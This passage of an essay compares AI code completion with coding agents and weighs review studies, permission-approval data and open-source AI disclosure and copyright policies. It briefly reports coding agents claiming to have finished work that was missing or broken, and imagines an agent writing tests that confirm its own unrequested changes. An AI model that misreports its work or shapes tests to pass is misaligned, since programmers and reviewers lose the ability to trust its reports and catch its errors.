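All of these tools still make accepting a suggestion as easy as possible. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) instead propose writing tools for prose that can't finish a task unless the writer keeps making choices.

One paper describes two prototypes for revising text. In the first, a writer asks a chat assistant for a revision but gets an empty box instead of a finished answer. Buttons offer a few possible next phrases, as on a phone keyboard, and the writer picks one or types something else. In the paper's imagined example, an editor is offered "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". She sees that all three exaggerate and returns to the article to work out what she wants to emphasise. The second prototype highlights words where the text could take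 a different direction. Pointing at one shows a possible alternative, but the writer has to make the change.

Arnold and Kim suggest measuring such tools by their amplification ratio, which is the entropy of the system's output divided by the entropy of the user's input. Entropy measures the amount of choice in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options is one bit. Suppose a model could complete `customer_total` in 1,024 equally likely ways. Its output has 10 bits of entropy, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A programmer who only accepts or rejects the suggestion contributes at most one bit, so the ratio is at least 10. If the programmer instead chose among four equally likely options at five points in the function, they would contribute two bits each time, or 10 in total, and the ratio would be 1.

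By this measure, ordinary completion is close to what Arnold and Kim want, because the letters in `order.am` already determine the result. The ratio roughly measures how far a suggestion goes beyond what the programmer has expressed. It doesn't account for intentions the programmer hasn't typed, so a line the programmer already had in mind could still have a high ratio.

In a code editor, a design like this might stop after `total += order.amount` and offer `return total`, a line that counts the orders, and a line that handles refunds. The programmer would then see the discount in advance, as one option among several. This example is hypothetical, since Arnold and Kim built their prototypes for prose and leave code as an open question.

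They have also tested the prototypes only informally, on themselves and a few others, and found the tools useful for small edits but not for large revisions. They concede that such tools produce plausible text less efficiently. A user could also tap through the buttons without thinking. In Arnold's earlier experiment with photo captions, even single-word suggestions made the writing more predictable, which is another reason for caution.

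The experiments on understanding suggest that extra effort helps only if it goes into thinking about the problem. Retyping the assistant's code made no notable difference to what Shen and Tamkin's developers learned. The students who had to write most of their game themselves understood it better, but they worked more slowly and their games were less complete.

Programmers may not tolerate a tool that requires a choice at every step. Some of Barke and colleagues' participants found even ordinary ghost text too distracting, and this would interrupt them far more. It would also be hard to justify for routine lines, where one press of Tab does no harm. A better design might require a choice only where the model's likely continuations would make the program behave differently, for example by applying a discount or leaving it out. The tool would then have to generate and compare several versions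 during a pause in typing, which is difficult.

A test of such a design would need to measure both its benefits and its drawbacks. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) offers a model for such a test, using code from a chatbot. Some of its 82 participants saw the code and an explanation immediately, while others first had to complete an exercise that covered the screen. The researchers measured how well people later solved similar problems without AI, and how much time and mental effort the exercises took. A version for ghost text could also include deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many programmers turned the feature off.

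## Does the comparison still hold for large edits and coding agents?

A tool maker can keep its suggestions short, but programmers increasingly ask AI for much larger pieces of work. The same person may use Tab to accept a field name and, later that day, accept a coding agent's pull request covering a dozen files. Everyone agrees about who wrote the field name, but whether the same reasoning covers the pull request depends on how well the four conditions hold as suggestions get larger.

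### From a word to a pull request

Suppose the shop starts selling abroad and needs order totals in several currencies. The programmer can complete `order.currency` after a few letters, accept a line that converts one amount, or accept a function that converts every order. If they add a `currency` parameter to `customer_total`, next-edit suggestions can update the calls to it one after another. Or they can ask an agent to support several currencies and get 400 changed lines, including tests, a table of exchange rates and a new library to download the rates.

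As the accepted unit grows, the programmer decides less often and each decision covers more code. Let q be the chance that a line contains something the programmer wouldn't want, and n the number of lines in the unit. If the lines are independent, the chance that the unit contains at least one such line is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With an invented q of 0.5%, the 400 lines would work out like this:

| Accepted unit | Decisions for 400 lines | Chance that a unit contains an unwanted line |
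|---|---|---|
| One line | 400 | 0.5% |
| Function of 10 lines | 40 | 4.9% |
| Set of edits, 50 lines | 8 | 22% |
| Pull request, 400 lines | 1 | 87% |

A programmer can simply reject a bad one-line suggestion. Rejecting every flawed pull request would mean rejecting nearly all of them, so the reviewer has to find the faulty lines, which average two in 400 in this example. Real faults often come in groups, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will get many lines wrong in the same way, and these groups are easier to notice than a single unrequested discount.

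Programmers also judge an agent's edits later than they judge autocomplete suggestions. Ghost text stays out of the file until someone presses Tab, but an agent edits the files first and then presents a diff, a list of the lines it added and deleted. In a typical example from *AIDev* (2026), which describes a dataset of pull requests by agents, GitHub's agent wrote a pull request, a human reviewer commented on it, and the agent made the correction in a further commit. Even with autocomplete, some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study accepted ghost text before deciding whether to keep it. One advantage of judging finished work is that the programmer can run it.

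### How far work has moved to agents

Cursor, which sells both kinds of tool, has published the most direct comparison. According to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026), Cursor had 2.5 times as many tab completion users as agent users in March 2025. By April 2026, it had twice as many agent users as tab completion users. These figures cover the number of users, rather than the amount of code or working time, and the ratio could change this much without anyone giving up completion. Cursor also had a commercial reason to stress the trend, because it was launching an interface for managing several agents at once. Some users disliked the new interface, and one complained that it "makes you lose any connection to your code".

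*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers said they used agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Both figures include anyone who uses an agent at all. Amplifying (2026), a research site, counted pull requests instead and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public ones on GitHub. This count misses private code and agents that leave no trace.

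Pull requests have also grown. Cursor reports that their median size among its users has more than doubled since January 2026, while the number of AI edits per developer has nearly tripled. But the most active 10% of users account for almost two thirds of the text that the models process. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that in Cursor's data the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week and a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000. For many developers, agents are an addition to their work, while a minority produce more code than anyone could have accepted line by line.

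### Reading the code or trying the program

When an agent writes the code, programmers look at different things. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, observed 11 students in two 20-minute sessions each, one with Copilot's chat assistant and one with Cursor's agent. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and leave the code to AI. Students applied the chat assistant's changes themselves, while the agent edited the files directly. They added features to a project of their own in one session and a form to an unfamiliar web program in the other. The researchers randomly assigned which tool each student used on which project.

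The researchers split the sessions into 187 cycles, each running from one prompt to the next, and recorded what the student looked at during each one.

| | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles in which students read code, own project | 73% | 29% |
| Cycles in which students read code, unfamiliar project | 62% | 34% |
| Cycles in which students looked at the running program, both projects | 47% | 83% |
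| Prompts about what the program should do, own project | 33% | 90% |
| Prompts about what the program should do, unfamiliar project | 28% | 72% |

The difference in reading was statistically significant despite the small sample (p = 0.006). With the agent, participants most often went straight from the prompt to the running program, without looking at the code or the agent's answer.

The 29% may understate how much of the agent's code students saw, because Schutz and colleagues counted reading a diff as reading the AI's output, not as reading code. The 73% may overstate how carefully students checked the chat assistant's work, because they had to open the code to put the changes in. The study did not measure understanding. Students did not complete significantly more or less of their tasks with the agent.

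The students also wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which recorded electrical activity in the brain. From these signals, Schutz and colleagues concluded that students had a higher mental load with the agent and felt largely indifferent to the outcome, even on their own projects. This evidence is much weaker than the reading figures because the signals were noisy and only three students provided usable recordings of working with the agent on their own projects.

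### Developers' habits before and after agents

A 20-minute session can't show whether people's habits change. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories from the *AIDev* dataset, comparing their work before and after they adopted agents on 11 measures of coding effort, testing and review. Habits also change for other reasons, so the study included 228 control developers from repositories with no agent activity. It used a method called difference-in-differences:

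effect ≈ (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

As an invented example of the method, suppose the average review shrinks from 5 comments to 3 in repositories with agents, and from 5 to 3.2 in those without. The estimated effect of agents is −2 − (−1.8) = −0.2 comments, so most of the decline has some other cause.

Awan found much the same for code review. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers adopted agents, but the same happened in the control repositories. The clearest difference associated with agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing improved slightly, and coding effort remained stable. Awan concludes that there is no evidence that developers put in less productive effort.

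This is good evidence that people don't simply stop caring when they adopt an agent, but weaker evidence that they still review code carefully. Control developers may have used AI completion, chat or agents that left no visible trace. If AI has made reviewers less thorough everywhere, the decline would appear as part of the general trend. The longer descriptions may not reflect extra human effort, because agents can write those too.

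Agents' pull requests may also receive less scrutiny than those written by people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which pull requests written partly by AI were merged faster, with fewer comments and reviews, than those written by people alone. Amplifying found a human reviewer for 44% of a small sample of 268 merged pull requests by agents. The people who requested the rest may have read them without leaving a record.

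### Approving what an agent does

Besides writing code, agents run commands, install libraries and delete files, and many ask for permission first. Like ghost text, these requests take one keypress to accept. But a command can delete data or expose a password without changing any code, so a programmer who reads the diff carefully may still never find out.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. To check whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

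The testers weren't risking their own files, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new default in which an automated check replaces most requests. Anthropic says this check blocked 89% of the same commands. Despite these reservations, a programmer who has approved dozens of requests in a row is evidently not a reliable safeguard.

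People pay more attention to substantive decisions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A programmer who rejects a plan has compared it with some idea of what they want, which is closer to judging a tab completion than approving a command is.

Supervision also changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, most commonly to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The interruptions are evidence that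 some users are watching, but they don't measure how many mistakes those users miss.

Developers vary in how carefully they review agents' requests. Among 107 practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues asked 203 agent users about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Not all of this is neglect, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable.

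Some developers no longer check code before it enters the project's history. Gergely's newsletter cites Cursor figures for commits that agents make without a manual step, which rose from about 10% to 40% within a month. The heading describes this as a share of changes, but the text describes it as a share of developers. The two could differ widely, since a few heavy users can produce most of the changes.

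### Can tests, specifications and review replace reading?

The heaviest users may be unable to read every line. Cursor's median user generates 700 lines a week, which take 35 minutes to read at three seconds a line. At the same pace, the 9,000 lines at the 90th percentile take seven and a half hours, and the 30,000 or more that the top 1% generate take at least 25 hours. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

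Supporters of agents can reply that programmers have always depended on code they haven't read. They use libraries and compilers because these have passed many tests and worked for other people. A detailed specification can also express the programmer's intent better than a half-typed function. For example, the programmer can specify that totals include no discounts and that exact halves round up, instead of leaving both choices to the model, as happened with the ten-line `customer_total`. A test with ten orders would then show whether the agent followed the specification.

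Unlike ghost text, the agent can also ask a question, such as "Should frequent customers get a discount?", and let the programmer decide before any code exists. In Anthropic's data, when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

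*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends reviewing routine updates quickly and examining changes that affect logins, encryption or infrastructure more closely. For people who build whole applications through conversation and can't read the code, it recommends secure default settings and automatic checks before publication.

If the same agent writes the program and its tests, it may decide to add a discount and then write a test that expects one. The tests will all pass without the programmer learning that the discount exists. The programmer can't rely on the agent's own report either, because 41% of Wu and colleagues' respondents often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. To review the code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff, and only 38% relied on automated tests.

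Even complete tests would not show that anyone understands the code. Two programmers could submit identical pull requests with identical test results even if one of them had studied every line and the other had read none. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes let an agent's code through without fully understanding it because they didn't have time to rewrite it, and 46% feared having to answer for code they hadn't fully grasped or no longer regarded as their own. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who used an agent produced better programs but understood them less well.

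A manager can answer for a program without understanding all of it, usually because somebody on the team does. With an agent's pull request, there may be nobody who understands the code unless a reviewer works through it. Confirming that the tests passed doesn't give the reviewer that understanding. Wu and colleagues note that more reliable agents could make reviewing harder, citing psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people get less practice at catching failures as a system fails less often.

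### Which conditions hold at each size

The table shows how well each condition usually holds when the programmer works in the ordinary way for a unit of that size. The entries are judgements based on the evidence, and individual cases will differ.

| Accepted unit | Prior intent | Effective checking | Little influence on the code | Understanding of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or name | Usually holds | Usually holds, at a glance | Mostly holds | Usually holds |
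| Line | Holds if the programmer has a plan | Often holds, but some people accept wrong lines | Mostly holds in established code | Usually holds |
| Function | Holds for the purpose, often not for the rules | Requires reading and tests of unusual cases | Uncertain | Holds only after careful reading |
| Set of edits | Holds if the first edit implies the others | Holds for routine changes | Holds for routine changes | Usually holds for routine changes |
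| Finished pull request | Holds for the goal, and for details in the specification | Depends on tests and review | Usually fails for details left open | Fails unless someone studies the code |

The number of lines in an edit matters less than the number of decisions. Renaming a function in forty files is a larger change than accepting the ten-line `customer_total`, but the programmer has already made the only decision involved. All four conditions can still hold when an agent does the renaming. They don't all hold when the request is "support several currencies" and nobody has said where the exchange rates should come from, or whether last year's orders should use last year's rates.

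Programmers can restore some of the conditions by designing the feature themselves, having the agent build it in small steps, and reading each diff before continuing. The result may then meet the checking and understanding conditions better than a function someone accepted as ghost text after a glance. But these steps take time, so an agent saves the most time for programmers who skip them.

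## Where do software projects draw the line between a typing aid and AI-written code?

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, and maintainers can't see how those changes were made, so many projects now have written rules on AI. Some of these rules use ordinary completion as the standard. Contributors have to disclose a suggestion only if it did more than save typing.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found that 118 had rules on AI use by contributors. Of these, 78% allowed AI help (60 welcomed it and 32 permitted it), while the other 26 projects discouraged or banned it. Contributors had to disclose AI use in 51%, and 74% required a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the code and takes responsibility for it. The disclosure figure is slightly too high because it includes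 Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, which only encourages disclosure.

Many policies require disclosure only if AI's contribution was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", without defining these words. Husum, Van de Velde and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when discussing disclosure for mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Husum thought basic AI use had become too common to mention and the cutoff was hard to define. He suggested leaving the cutoff to the contributor's judgement, while Van de Velde preferred the reviewer's.

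Projects that compare AI to a code editor can still have different rules about disclosing its use. The database project ClickHouse, which Hora and Robbes quote, calls AI a normal tool "similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard" and requires no disclosure. (An IDE is a code editor with other programming tools built in.) *AI usage* (2026), another project's policy, calls AI "merely an (hyper-) advanced IDE" but requires contributors to disclose every use of it.

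### Exempting completions that only save typing

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* cover contributions to the core of the Linux operating system. They exempt typing aids, such as the completion of identifiers (names in the code), common boilerplate (standard code repeated with little variation) and trivial patterns. The guidelines apply once a tool has created "a meaningful amount of content", for example when a chatbot writes a new function to sort a list. The tool doesn't have to use AI, so a fix suggested by the kernel's own rule-based style checker also counts.

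Linebender, a group of Rust graphics projects, lets contributors autocomplete single lines or small blocks of boilerplate without disclosure, but they must disclose completions of large blocks or entire functions. Because most Rust statements end with a semicolon, the policy's rule of thumb is that a completion with several semicolons needs disclosure. The policy also treats writing a comment that describes the code and then pressing Tab a few times as almost the same as using an agent.

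The graphics editor Graphite also bases its rules on what the contributor would have written without the tool. Its *AI contribution policy* exempts single-line completions "you would have otherwise written yourself". Contributors may copy snippets of under 40 lines from a chat assistant, but they must disclose them and check that every line is consistent with how they would have written it.

llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, uses prior intent. It exempts trivial completions, but only those "that you have already conceptualized in your mind". A copy of its rules in a fork of llama.cpp, a separately maintained version of the project, has the shorter wording "trivial autocomplete", which no longer mentions what the contributor was thinking.

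A single line can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the programmer has written the loop in `customer_total` and the editor suggests `if count >= 10:`. The suggestion is short enough for Linebender's exemption, but if the programmer hadn't thought of a discount, it fails Graphite's test and llama.cpp's. Large mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable in fifty places, can also fail a size test, though the kernel guidelines explicitly exempt them.

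Some projects look at the whole pull request instead of individual suggestions. Coder, which makes development software, applies its *AI Contribution Guidelines* only if AI generated most of the pull request. A contributor could therefore accept the ten-line `customer_total` suggestion in a pull request they mostly wrote themselves without disclosing it. This rule is simple to follow, but even a single accepted line can matter more than the rest of the pull request.

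### Rust's test of whether there was another way

The Rust programming language has a stricter policy for its main repository, which contains the compiler. Five of the project's teams adopted the policy, and Nelson (2026) then announced it in August in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Contributors may use language models to answer questions, analyse and check, but generally not to create.

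The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* makes an exception for trivial changes. A change is trivial if there is no other way to write it, or if the other ways are nearly identical. One example is a type signature that another part of the program already dictates. Even trivial changes need disclosure. The policy treats editor completions and chat output the same way, though it says most completions will probably be trivial.

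Nontrivial code falls under an experiment with stricter conditions. The contributor must find a willing reviewer before opening the pull request, test the code thoroughly and disclose the model's part in it. The contributor and reviewer must both commit to understanding the code fully. Contributors outside the project's organisation must also avoid code where a mistake could undermine Rust's safety guarantees.

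The line `total += order.amount` would be trivial because its main alternative, `total = total + order.amount`, is nearly the same. The complete five-line function from the beginning would not be trivial, because a Python programmer could replace its loop with `return sum(order.amount for order in orders)`.

This alternatives test is closely related to the third condition, that the tool has little influence on the code. If there is only one sensible way to write a line, the tool can hardly have changed it. Unlike Graphite's test, it doesn't require anyone to guess what a particular programmer would have done. But it can be too strict. A programmer who always writes loops would have written the five-line function anyway, but under this test it still isn't trivial because there are other ways to write it.

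The test also depends on what counts as an alternative. Once a shop has decided on a 5% discount, there are few ways to write `total = total * 0.95`. But the main choice was whether to have a discount at all, so a reviewer has to count omitting the line as an alternative.

### How Ghostty's exemption disappeared

The terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI help in August 2025, almost certainly with an exemption for trivial tab completion. In *Add a "mandatory PR contents" section in the contribution docs*, Bulatov added a similar rule for the code editor Zed and noted that he had paraphrased Ghostty's. Zed's rule exempts trivial tab completion if it is "limited to single keywords or short phrases".

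About half of Ghostty's pull requests carried an AI-use disclosure within weeks, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. Contributors were evidently willing to disclose that they used AI, although nobody knows how many others used it without saying so.

Ghostty replaced the rule in January 2026. Its new *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to disclose "All AI usage in any form" and has no exemption for completion. Taken literally, it covers even a single field name supplied by a language model. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (2026), Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, wrote that agents had made it too easy to submit large amounts of bad work. He described the policy as a response to careless people, not as opposition to AI. He didn't mention completion, so he may have dropped the exemption to keep the rule simple rather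 than because short completions had caused trouble.

The policy applies only to outside contributors. Maintainers can use AI at their own discretion, because they have shown good judgement. An outside contributor must therefore disclose a Tab completion that a maintainer would not have to, so the rule depends as much on trust in the person as on the code. Other projects have adopted the stricter wording, including the debugger Delve in its *AI Usage Policy*.

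### Can editing make generated code the programmer's own?

Rust's policy also treats model-generated text as "originally created by an LLM" no matter how much a person edits it afterwards. The Rust Project's reason is that a text's origin sets its style, which is very hard to change later.

This is true of any text as a statement about the past. As a claim about style, it has some support, since repositories that mention AI tools have longer names on average. But the same policy tells reviewers that "Style is not evidence" that someone used a model, and warns that such accusations often affect people who write English as a second language. Both can be true, because a difference between averages is weak evidence about one contributor. If reviewers can't recognise a model's style in a particular change, style is a weak reason to treat that change differently.

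If the programmer deletes the description, the counter, the discount and the rounding from the ten-line `customer_total`, the result is identical to the five-line function that another programmer might type by hand. The difficulty is that the origin test requires different treatment for these identical functions.

A better reason for disclosure is that a reviewer wants to know how far to trust the contributor's understanding. Linebender asks for disclosure even when the contributor has double-checked everything, because its maintainers find that people overestimate how well they understand code an agent wrote. The Rostock experiment on finding bugs supports this. But someone who noticed the discount and removed it has clearly read the function.

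The kernel guidelines also cover a generated file that someone has "cleaned up by hand". llama.cpp's general guide, *Contributors*, classifies AI code as AI-generated even after someone edits it, but the project's more detailed instructions allow maintainers to accept extensively edited code. The contributor must fully understand what the model first produced, be able to fix problems in it and be ready to discuss it with reviewers.

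The projects also disagree about code that a contributor types after seeing a model's answer. Rust contributors may privately generate several solutions, learn from them and write their own from scratch without disclosing that they did so. Linebender requires disclosure if the code follows a model's plan or outline, even if the model wrote none of the final text.

### Contributors with injured wrists

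Rust's policy drew objections on the project's forum. In the thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked about AI completion that reduces keystrokes but doesn't take over the work. Another participant replied that trivial completions were acceptable if disclosed, but thought the disclosure requirement was "probably overboard" and was open to relaxing it.

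One post compared AI completion with older versions of IntelliSense. Its writer usually uses AI completion for acceleration, pressing Tab to spare their injured wrists when they already know exactly what to write. They had also used it for exploration, describing a task in a comment and receiving an obscure video-conversion command they didn't know. The injury is a good reason to exempt the first use, but it doesn't make the second any more like ordinary completion.

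Disclosure is a small burden, because it takes one sentence in a pull request and doesn't require anyone to mention an injury. The rules for longer completions are a bigger obstacle, because a new contributor has to find a willing reviewer before submitting one. Someone who types with pain can't avoid this as easily by writing the code by hand. An exemption for code the contributor already had in mind, like llama.cpp's, would cover completions that only replace typing.

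Another question in the thread was about speech recognition that uses a language model to correct misheard words. One person replied that this was acceptable if the software transcribes what the speaker said, for example by choosing between `foo_bar` and `FooBar`. Guessing that the speaker meant a different variable would go beyond transcription, much as continuing a programmer's work goes beyond completing a word.

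Other contributors were more doubtful about exempting completion. One had used Copilot for everything from typo corrections to edits across several functions, and found its larger suggestions sometimes "almost right yet subtly wrong". By contrast, a contributor with over 100 pull requests thought reviewers should judge code on its merits, and felt patronised when someone moved their review request to a mentoring channel.

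Nelson explains why the project no longer judges code on its merits alone. A polished pull request used to be a sign that its author had put in effort, understood the code and might stay to help. With language models, it may be a sign of none of these, and the repository already had 1,281 open pull requests when the policy came out. This is a strong reason to ask newcomers about AI, but a weaker reason to ask a contributor who has shown reviewers their understanding for a decade.

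### Copyright's threshold of originality

The Rust Project says its definition of a trivial change drew on copyright's threshold of originality. In the United States, copyright protects a text only if its author made at least a few creative choices. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused protection to an alphabetical telephone directory, regardless of the work it took to compile. Code that a programmer can write in only one way likewise leaves no room for creative choice.

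The policy also cites *Google v. Oracle*, the 2021 ruling that Google's copying of API declarations was fair use. The parallel is looser because the court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the declarations, and so didn't decide whether they were original enough.

Copyright in AI output depends mainly on whether a human or the machine made the choices. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects the output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Writing a prompt is not enough, but authors who use AI as an aid keep the protection of their own work. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* adds that repeated prompting doesn't help, because it resembles the hard work that the Supreme Court rejected as a basis for copyright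 in *Feist*.

The report also covers people who give a model their own work to modify. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), their own expression remains protected, but the AI-generated elements alone are not protected. AI completion is similar because the model extends code the programmer has written, so by this reasoning the programmer keeps whatever rights they had in that code. The line `total += order.amount` is probably too small and obvious for anyone to own. The programmer who accepts the ten-line version chose to keep it but didn't determine its wording, so they would probably own their changes but not the suggestion itself.

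Copyright registration also has a kind of size test. According to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Copyrightability*, people who register a work should describe what the human author contributed and disclose any AI-generated material unless it is *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter.

Later court decisions have settled only the case of a work made entirely by AI. Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image that he said an AI system had created by itself. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that copyright requires a human to have authored the work "in the first instance", according to NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The ruling doesn't settle the copyright status of a function that a person designed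 and a model partly wrote.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney, edited it in Photoshop and tried to register the whole image. The U.S. Copyright Office argues in its *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the machine's image remained part of the work even after his changes. This resembles Rust's origin test. But according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*, the Office also said that Allen could have registered his edits alone. Copyright law can therefore separate a work's human and machine parts, while Rust's policy gives the whole text one label. The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) finds no clear rule yet on how much a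 human must contribute.

Copyright is also a poor guide to what a reviewer should examine. It protects how a program is written but not the idea behind it, so anyone may write software that gives a shop's frequent customers 5% off. The shop cares far more about the discount than about how the line of code that applies it is worded.

Software projects can use the word "author" differently from the Copyright Office, which is deciding ownership. Under the *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, "The contributor is always the author" and is fully accountable. Because this rule assigns responsibility, it can apply even to a patch that the Office would regard as largely unprotected by copyright. An open-source project's licence relies on copyright, so it may have little force over a function that nobody owns.

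### Three completions under different rules

The table applies the policies to three completions from the shop's program. The first is the field name `amount`, which the editor finds by its own analysis. The other two, the loop and the discount, come from a language model, and the programmer had only the loop in mind. Where a policy is ambiguous, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Project and main test | `amount` | `total += order.amount` | Ten-line function |
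|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel: typing aid or new content | Exempt | Exempt as a trivial pattern | Disclose |
| Linebender: size | Exempt | Exempt | Disclose |
| Graphite: single line the programmer would have written | Exempt | Exempt | Outside the accepted uses of completion |
| llama.cpp: prior intent | Exempt | Exempt | Disclose |
| Rust Project: alternatives and origin | Not covered, as no language model is involved | Disclose as a trivial change | Disclose and meet the experiment's conditions |
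| Zed's rule by Bulatov: keyword or short phrase | Exempt | Unclear | Disclose |
| Ghostty, 2026: any AI use | Not covered | Disclose | Disclose and be able to explain it |
| Coder: main author of the pull request | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if most of the pull request is the programmer's own |

The policies treat the field name the same way, and most would require disclosure of the whole function. They differ most on the middle example, the line of code, even though the programmer had it in mind and would have written much the same. Rust and Ghostty require disclosure because a language model was involved, while the other projects mostly decide based on what the model contributed.

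None of these entries depends on whether the code is correct. A programmer who has tested the function with a tenth order still has to disclose it under most of the rules, while one who accepted the single line without looking at it often doesn't have to.

### What reviewers can enforce

The counterfactual and prior-intent tests are hard to enforce because they depend on what was in the contributor's mind. A reviewer sees the finished change but not the ghost text, the contributor's plan or the keys they pressed. Even an honest contributor can get the tests wrong, because a plausible suggestion can feel like their own idea.

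Contributors can easily apply a size test to their own work by counting semicolons before pressing Tab, but reviewers can't, because a finished function looks the same whether it arrived as one suggestion or as ten separate lines. Reviewers can apply the alternatives test by reading the change, but they learn only whether the change is trivial, not whether a model wrote it.

Checking where code came from would require records from the editor. Hashimoto eventually wants to require full transcripts of AI help that contributors can match to the changes in the code, but in January 2026 he thought too few tools supported this. For code completion, the records would also have to include suggestions that the programmer read and then typed by hand. Linebender asks contributors not to declare that a pull request is free of AI, because nobody can verify it.

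The Rust Project acknowledges that it can't enforce many of its rules. It tells reviewers not to go looking for violations, and reserves formal penalties for people who misrepresent their use of a model. Nelson explains that a simple duty to disclose lets moderators judge what a contributor did and consider intent only when deciding how to respond. This is the best argument for including trivial completions in that duty. If contributors could leave out suggestions that matched what they already intended to write, someone who hid a generated function could claim it was an honest mistake. But the broader the rule, the more often careful people will break it by forgetting to disclose a suggestion that didn't matter.

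Reviewers can check understanding more directly by asking questions. The kernel guidelines require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. The Docusaurus project, which maintains Meta's documentation tool and is one of those Hora and Robbes quote, expects contributors to explain every line, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Community Health Toolkit's *AI Assistance Guidelines*, for software used in health programmes, combine this requirement with an exemption for "simple tab-completion". A reviewer of `customer_total` could ask what happens at the tenth order and why, which a contributor who had overlooked the discount would struggle to answer.

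Such questions take up the time that the rules are supposed to save, and a contributor can paste them into a chatbot. Nelson reports that people already do this with review comments. Ghostty's policy requires contributors to be able to explain their changes without AI, which a reviewer can't verify in a written exchange. The project later began requiring newcomers to introduce their proposal in their own words before submitting code, and it automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for.
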